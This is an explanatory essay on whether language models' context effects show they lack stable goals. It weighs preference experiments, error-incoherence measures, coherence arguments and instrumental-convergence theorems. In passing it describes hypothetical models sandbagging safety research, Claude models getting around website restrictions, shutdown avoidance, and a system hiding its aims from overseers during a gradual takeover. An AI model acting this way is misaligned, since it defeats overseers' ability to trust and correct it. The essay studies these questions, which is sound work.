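In the tower and grid experiments, researchers gave the model a goal and observed how it pursued it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have stable preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose the one they preferred from each pair they were shown. They showed pairs in both orders and repeated the questions.

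They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and predicts that the model will prefer *x* to *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

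This description fitted larger models better. They were also more decisive, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed preference cycles, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. In two-stage scenarios, they valued a starting position roughly according to where it was likely to lead, but not when the stated chances were unrealistic. Valuing something as a means to an end is closer to having a goal than merely ranking outcomes is.

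Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest.

One example from Mazeika and colleagues shows a context effect that seems to leave the model's underlying preferences unchanged. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option that was. But it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. So the letter or position decided the choice only at the intermediate amount. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the way a model expresses indifference when it must pick one option. They support this by showing that the fitted values predict held-out answers better when such cases count as ties.

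That evidence does not settle the matter, because a model with a weak preference and a stronger bias toward "A" would give the same answers. Averaging over both orders would hide the preference, as Buecheler and colleagues warned. The bias could also decide choices over a wide range of amounts. GPT-4o's preference overcomes it somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, but testing three amounts is not enough to locate the point more precisely, and a trader could make a good deal of money within that range.

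Critics also point out that the rankings come from forced answers to hypothetical questions, which may not predict what a model does when it acts. Even the museum question required only a verbal answer. Another problem is that every question offered exactly two outcomes. The fitted formula assumes that an outcome's value does not depend on the menu, and pairs alone cannot test that assumption. The formula could fit a model's choices between pairs perfectly even if the model showed a large decoy effect with three options. Buchanan and Foster did find large menu effects in models with few cycles.

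### The same values inside a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings changed little with the language, spelling, labels or wording of the questions, or when a long software log came before them. The model's task stayed the same throughout, whereas *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeats the experiment with different tasks, using 50 outcomes and five models. The models made their choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated purpose. Including a companion experiment on countries, the study covers more than 1.2 million choices.

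The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The correlation between rankings in two settings averaged 0.96, and outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. Large events such as nuclear war kept nearly the same rank. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of settings, and these changes were most common for outcomes involving animals and human lives.

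Trade-offs were less stable than ranks. Mazeika and colleagues had used the fitted values to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would give up for one life in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes. Between two settings, rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some rates changed by a factor of over 100, but the median is more informative than these extremes because a ratio becomes very unstable when one of its two values is close to zero.

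Paraphrasing the question affected choices much less than changing the setting did. In the experiment on countries, Llama-3.3-70B judged, for example, which of two countries was more democratic or had better vibes. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between settings, 10% of comparisons between paraphrases and 5% of comparisons between sampling temperatures. A test that only rewords the question can therefore make a model's values look much more fixed than they are.

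The average rank change between settings was about the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, as for Llama-3.1-8B, at 2.6 and 2.7 places. Claude had the highest share of significant rank changes, 33% of comparisons against Llama's 12%, but this could be because its answers were less noisy, which makes a shift of a given size easier to detect.

These results fit the idea of surface violations in one sense, since most of the movement was between outcomes that the model ranked close together. But people may see a large difference between those outcomes, so a small shift in the ranking can reverse a choice that matters a great deal. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for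 none in the other three settings.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* leaves open whether the model's preferences differed between the settings or whether it had the same preferences and guessed that readers of a Reddit post would want a different answer. In the second case, the model would be like a screenwriter, whose values don't change when villains and heroes make different choices. Either way, the experiment shows that values measured in one setting are a poor guide to the choices a model will make in another.

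A model's response to framing can be evidence of its preferences. Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks when the prompt describes them as safety research than when it describes matched tasks as capabilities research, and its written reasoning includes ethical doubts about the safety work. Those doubts would suggest that the description mattered because the model had preferences about the purpose of the work, so the two tasks were different options for the model. An experimenter who saw only the completion rates might instead call this an ordinary framing effect and conclude that the model had no settled aims.

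### Errors that vary from run to run

A different kind of evidence against stable goals comes from repeating the same task. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a system without a goal should fail in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* makes this measurable by dividing error into squared bias, which comes from the average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from answers differing between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

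error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose an agent writes code that passes a test in 70% of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21), or 0.7. For a single pass-or-fail test, this ratio always equals the pass rate, so it can be read as the chance that a fresh attempt would fix a failure.

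Alexander Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. This controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but longer reasoning can also make more of the possible answers look plausible, which would spread the answers out even if the model's aims were perfectly stable.

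The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but stayed about the same or became slightly more incoherent on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Larger models came closer to the minimum overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. Allowing more reasoning reduced incoherence a little in most models. Averaging several attempts reduced it more, with variance inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

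RobertM's critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects mainly that the ratio leaves out how large the total error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0. In the code example, an agent that goes from passing a test 30% of the time to 70% becomes more incoherent by this measure, though most people would say it had become better at pursuing its goal.

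RobertM also argues that the paper emphasizes the wrong results on model size. In most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The bias of the small models that imitated an optimizer came from lack of ability, so it is a poor stand-in for the pursuit of a wrong goal.

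One of the researchers replied and accepted part of the criticism. The researcher acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A later version of the blog post accompanying *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "error incoherence" and describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. It keeps the finding about longer reasoning, which it describes as the most robust, and still presents the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like models pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue.

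The measure also depends on the experimenter's choice of correct answer. An agent that wants money for itself might take it from a different account on each run. Its behavior would vary a lot relative to the assigned task, even though it was consistent with the agent's own aim. Reaching the same outcome by different routes is part of what makes a system goal-directed, and a measure that compares actions only with the intended ones can wrongly score it as disorder.

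Another reason the measure doesn't capture menu effects is that it counts a shift that recurs in every run as bias. Suppose laptop B is the right choice for a user, and a model picks it in 90% of runs when only A and B are on offer. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. The shop then adds the decoy D, and the model picks B in only 60% of runs. Measured on this new menu alone, the squared bias is 0.16, the variance is 0.24 and error-incoherence is 0.6. The model now counts as more coherent, even though the decoy has made its choices depend on an irrelevant option. If D made the model choose A every time, error-incoherence would be 0, the same as for a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal.

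To detect the decoy effect, an experimenter would have to vary the menu between runs and treat the runs as attempts at one question. With D present in half of them, the model would pick B in 75% of runs overall. The variance would be 0.1875, with 0.0225 coming from the change of menu and the rest from ordinary randomness. *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly varies, between attempts, the worked examples that precede each science and general knowledge question. It does not vary decoys, so its results do not show how much menu effects contribute to models' failures.

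## How much consistency a dangerous optimizer needs

Language models can stick to a task even though irrelevant details affect many of their choices. Whether such a system could also do catastrophic harm depends on how much consistency that would require. Skeptics say that only a utility maximizer would be consistent enough. This premise comes from people who worried about AI, who argued for years that sufficiently advanced systems would behave as maximizers and would be dangerous for that reason.

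### Coherence arguments and their critics

The forecast came from *coherence arguments*, which connect inconsistency with waste. A strategy is *dominated* if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better, by the agent's own standards. The usual argument is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and that a highly capable agent would notice this and stop. The conclusion is that highly capable agents would maximize expected utility.

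Grace (2021) gives an example of such waste in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership provided.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion is almost empty even if it is true. As the twitching creature illustrated, any behavior fits some utility function. An agent can also avoid exploitation without having goals. If an agent always takes the action whose name starts with "A", traders cannot exploit it in any meaningful sense, because it doesn't seem to want anything. Such an agent could even be intelligent, with an accurate model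 of the world that never affects its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But then the reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people want to build it, which the coherence argument does not establish.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* says that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses a connection. If treating a system as a maximizer helps people predict what it will do, the system will probably seem goal-directed to them. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on a similar idea.

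Another objection is that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximize expected utility follow dominated strategies. People usually have in mind a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that preferences between gambles fit expected utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two are transitivity and the independence axiom. *Continuity* roughly rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. *Completeness* requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem does not address whether violating these axioms leads to losses. Philosophers have used money pumps to argue that it does, but those arguments need further assumptions.

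The assumptions are especially doubtful in the case of completeness. Suppose a shopper has no preference between the light laptop A and the large-screen laptop B, and still has none when A is discounted by $5. An indifferent shopper would then prefer A, so this shopper isn't indifferent but has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness. A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping the shopper's A for B, then B for a scratched A. The shopper has no preference against either swap but ends up with a worse laptop than they started with.

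The shopper can prevent this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up A, they keep B. If their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming, this rule never requires them to act against a preference. The shopper avoids dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximizer. Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because the money-pump arguments for them in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book assume it.

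Under the rule, the choice between B and the scratched laptop depends on whether A was available earlier. Here, this dependence on context protects the chooser from a loss, but only if the chooser remembers what it turned down.

Preferential gaps may also explain some of the inconsistency in experiments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational chooser can look only partly rational when it has to state a preference between options it cannot compare. Most experiments on models force a choice, so when a model has no preference between two options, a decoy or an option's letter could decide the choice without overriding a preference. A gap can remain even after one option improves a good deal, so context could also decide between outcomes that are very different for the people they affect.

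### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it can make some behaviors more likely than others. A system's next action also depends on what is going on inside it. In one of her examples, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to resolve its conflict and drive off.

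The gym assistant resembles the second couple if its goals are for the user to have a good membership and to save money, but it weighs these goals differently from one choice to the next. It then gives away money it values and gets nothing in return. Grace says this could lead the assistant to reform itself, its makers to fix it, or more consistent assistants to replace it.

She also expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. If a creature doesn't care whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Its aims would stay roughly the same, and it would waste less in pursuing them. Similarly, a company makes less progress in any direction if it keeps changing chief executives and plans than if it sticks with one plan.

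This is a good answer to the claim that coherence is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that it has not been strong enough to make people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. AI developers can change their products much faster than evolution changes people, and Buchanan and Foster needed only some extra training to make a small model far less sensitive to an added portfolio. But developers respond to what customers notice and pay for, so they have a strong reason to fix an assistant that wastes money and much less reason to fix one whose choice between two equally good toasters depends on their order in a list.

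### Between a thermostat and a maximizer

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a system that pushes toward particular outcomes without being a utility maximizer. Such a system may bring about an outcome in many circumstances but pass up a good opportunity to do so.

Every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, because no physical system can do enough computation to maximize exactly. If catastrophe required an exact maximizer, no machine could cause a catastrophe, however intelligent it was. A sensible version of the premise must therefore be that catastrophe requires something close to a maximizer, and the disagreement is about how close it must be.

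Grace imagines a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, a little further along, a thermostat that also controls the windows. Near the other end, she places a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She thinks people may not be very far along this spectrum but already seem enough like maximizers to be alarming. If she is right, a dangerous system needs no more consistency than people have.

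Grace contrasts people with *weak pseudo-agents*, which make an outcome much more likely but behave even less like maximizers than people do. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would work well in the house its designers had in mind, but it would not look for new ways to tidy, cope with a very different house, or try to improve itself. Grace doubts that the market will always favor stronger agents. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal too vigorously is a nuisance to its owner.

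Weak pseudo-agents are a plausible kind of safe and useful AI, but context effects are a poor way to recognize them. The tidying robot might make the same choice every time because its rules ignore what other options are available. A burglar might choose between two houses on a whim and still be very good at finding a way in. The burglar differs from the robot in searching for new routes to a goal, but a decoy experiment tests only whether a system evaluates its options consistently.

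On that second question, current models look less like the robot than Grace guessed in 2022, when she thought AI training probably produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes. Agents now finish long software tasks that require them to find and fix unexpected problems. When Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly found a way around a restriction. Both involve searching for new routes, though on a much smaller scale than building a mining empire.

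### Why most people do not seek unlimited control

So far, the human comparison has mainly supported worries about AI, but it can also support optimism. People show context effects and pursue goals effectively, yet hardly any of them try to take over the world. Perhaps the same will be true of AI systems that resemble people in the first two ways.

This would be surprising if having goals naturally led to seeking power. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, a wide range of goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few things, such as money, influence and its own survival, because these help with almost any goal. In Grace's example of how this could create conflict, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for it.

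Yet Grace's own goals, such as finding a good romance, do not lead her to attempt world conquest. Conquest might help if it were free and easy, but it would be so difficult and expensive that it isn't worth considering. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a different reason in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

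Neither explanation depends on inconsistency. A perfectly consistent person with Thorstad's values would also leave the bank alone, and one with Grace's goals would still find conquest a poor way to meet someone. The human case therefore gives reason for optimism about systems that share human values or face similar drawbacks. Decoy effects are at most weak evidence that a model shares those values. It may have learned both from the same human text, but it could easily have learned one without the other.

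One reply to the optimists is that people restrain one another because their abilities are similar. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to help, and rivals can organize against him. People have been less restrained where power was less evenly balanced. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, although they later had many local allies. An AI system that was far more capable than people, or that could run as thousands of cooperating copies, might gain control much more easily than any human could.

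This reply is strong because it attributes human restraint to something that may not apply to AI. It is still unclear how much easier taking control would be for AI. Grace accepts that it might be easier, but questions whether the difference would be large enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious one. She also points out that AI systems would face people who have AI tools of their own. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that even if most advanced systems did not want to control the future, a single one that did could be enough. That is true only if the others could not or would not stop it, so the number of power-seeking systems matters less than their advantage over everyone else.

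Armies and governments made up of inconsistent people have carried out genocides and wars of conquest, which is another reason to doubt the optimists. This history refutes the claim that inconsistent choosers cannot do great deliberate harm together. It is weaker evidence about a single inconsistent system, because groups can catch their members' mistakes. But developers can give AI agents written plans, records and other agents to check their work, so a single model's inconsistency may not carry over to the organization it works in.

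Corporations are a more hopeful example. Grace applies the basic argument for AI catastrophe to corporations, which are also goal-directed, powerful and imperfectly aligned with human interests. They cause serious problems, but most people do not expect them to end humanity. This may be because corporations consist of people, are not intelligent enough or are not coherent enough. If so, Grace replies, anyone making the argument about AI must show that AI systems are different in the relevant way. The first explanation seems the most important, since employees can refuse to carry out a plan that would kill their families. That safeguard would weaken as AI systems took over the employees' work, even if the systems were no more coherent than the people they replaced.

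The fate of other species is the least reassuring comparison. Humans have driven many animals to extinction without being maximizers, and usually without wanting to, because they wanted food and land. But human dominance is a poor guide to what one clever individual can do. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over many generations. Grace guesses that AI systems would be even better than people at learning from accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. The comparison is therefore less relevant to one slightly superhuman system than to a large population of systems whose goals leave little room for people.

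### From having goals to seeking power

Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often conflate three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that agents with those goals will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe needs the last claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, but many arguments support only the first. The bank example shows that an agent can find power useful and still have other values that stop it from seizing more.

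The best-known attempt to put the thesis on a mathematical footing is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They treat the power of a state *s*, meaning a situation the agent can be in, as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onward if it acts perfectly, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. E averages over the different rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favor states that keep more options open.

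Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places in it, and cares only about where it ends up. If the four outcomes have four different values, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutting down is best in 6 of these, and one of the places in the room is best in the other 18. An agent whose values were assigned at random would therefore avoid shutdown three times out of four.

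One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent may want to keep its options open so that it can save whales, and it may not want those options badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

He also doubts that the threat would survive a simple fix. A designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 100 states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With only three states in the room, about 97% of the shuffled values would favor Dreamland. Perhaps real agents would behave that way, and designers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states was not a good guide to its behavior in the first place.

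His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. It is not by luck that a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options means that more of the shuffles rank a crime highest, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Training similarly favors some values over others.

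These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast of how trained systems will behave, but they are less effective against the informal worry that training could produce a harmful goal. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be slightly misaligned, for example by valuing green tea a little too highly, but sees no good reason to expect the extreme misalignment that a catastrophe would require. Part of his evidence is that language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to speed up its research by giving everyone tumors.

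A model's answers about imaginary cases are limited evidence of how it will act. Thorstad discusses a simple game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys for their own sake, and he thinks a modern language model is unlikely to make that mistake. Yet GPT-OSS-20B sometimes made a detour for a useless key. The detour was harmless and falls far short of the misalignment that Thorstad asks critics to demonstrate, but it suggests that broad training does not always remove such habits. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* adds that values can be close enough to human ones in familiar situations and still lead to very bad results when a powerful system searches for extreme ways to satisfy them.

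Context effects have little bearing on this dispute. The definition of power assumes that the agent acts optimally, since *V*\* is the best total it could achieve. But Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many decision procedures that are not optimal. If Thorstad is right that AI systems will not seek catastrophic amounts of power, the reason is what they value and how they learn it. The presence or absence of a decoy effect would not change whether a system is dangerous.

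### When a lapse prevents harm

Inconsistency protects against harms that require many correct steps, but offers almost no protection against harms that a single act can cause when the system has many opportunities. Suppose a disaster requires 50 correct steps in a row and a system takes the right step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and it cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of causing the disaster is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Now suppose a single act is enough, such as releasing a pathogen the system already has, and the system takes only 1% of its opportunities to do so. Over 500 independent opportunities, the chance that it acts at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, even though it pursues harm far less consistently than the first system.

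Most serious plans fall between these extremes. A system trying to seize control of a company's computers would need many steps, but it could retry those that failed. It would need to keep returning to the same plan and to prefer steps that advance the plan to steps that wreck it, but it could be inconsistent about unrelated choices, such as laptops, jam or which painting to save from a fire. If the plan mattered greatly to the system, its preferences between helpful and harmful steps would be strong, so a context effect that only breaks near-ties would affect which steps it chose more than whether the plan succeeded.

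A system needs more consistency if it has to hide its aims. If it goes through 500 inspections and has a 1% chance of giving itself away at each, the overseers have a 99.3% chance of catching it. This is probably the best reason to hope that inconsistency will help, because a gradual takeover would usually have to stay hidden for a long time. But inconsistency would help here only if context effects can change choices between options that differ greatly in value. For a system with a secret plan, staying hidden is much better than being found out, so effects that only change choices between options of similar value would not make it confess.

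Harms that build up over years across many copies of a model also require a fairly stable goal. If 60% of the copies push toward some outcome and 40% push equally hard against it, their net effect is 20% of what it would be if they all pushed the same way. Models whose priorities change between a news article and a school essay might partly cancel each other out like this. But they might still agree on the few things that matter most for the outcome, as the five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* largely did about nuclear war.

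The classic example, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, needs the most consistency because the machine must put paperclips first in every choice. A less consistent machine might leave some things alone but could still do great harm, for example by using most of the world's farmland. Some harms require no goal at all. An agent that controls a power station could cause an accident through a single erratic choice.

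Inconsistency can also make a system more dangerous. A system might optimize for finishing a project and give no weight to what happens to bystanders. If two plans finish the project equally well but one of them kills people, the system ranks them equally, so the order in which they are listed may decide which one it chooses. An evaluator who tests only one order may see the harmless plan every time and conclude that the system is safe.

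### Whether a system would correct itself

If a system could remove its own inconsistencies, evidence of them today would be a poor guide to its later behavior. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* predicts that superintelligent AI will arise by repeatedly modifying itself, with pseudo-agents as only an early stage. The system would either keep cycling through the same changes, which would not be very intelligent, or reach a point where it saw nothing left to fix. It would then look coherent to itself and, because it would be more intelligent than people, to them as well.

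Grace had already given an example of how self-correction can fail. A creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two fruits equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so the correction has moved the inconsistency without removing it. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than real improvements, but doesn't know.

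The reply that many quick repairs would eventually succeed is plausible for a system that can examine all its preferences at once, but such a system would not necessarily become a maximizer. Shah notes that an agent may leave a failure in place because fixing it is not worth the trouble. A system can therefore stop modifying itself while some inconsistencies remain.

Whether a context effect is worth removing depends on the stakes. Suppose the order of the options leads an agent to make the wrong choice 5% of the time, and it could prevent this by spending one cent on a second look. If a wrong choice loses ten cents, the error costs half a cent on average, so the agent should leave it alone. If a wrong choice loses $1 million, the average cost is $50,000, and the agent should look again. An agent that reasoned this way would keep its context effects in small decisions and remove them from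 large ones. We would then learn little from experiments with cheap products about how it makes the choices that matter most to it.

Removing an inconsistency can also make a system worse at its job. Jev became less accurate when Rajput and colleagues asked it about each option separately, so a system aiming for accuracy would have had good reason to reject that change. An agent with preferential gaps likewise gains little by inventing a preference if it can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down.

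When researchers warned models about decoys or position, the models were not very good at correcting themselves. But an agent can act more consistently without changing its preferences. It can calculate the answer, as reasoning models do with simple gambles. It can also write a program that compares prices, or shuffle the options and ask several copies of itself. An agent with a harmful goal could use these methods for the few decisions on which its plan depended, even if position still affected its other choices.
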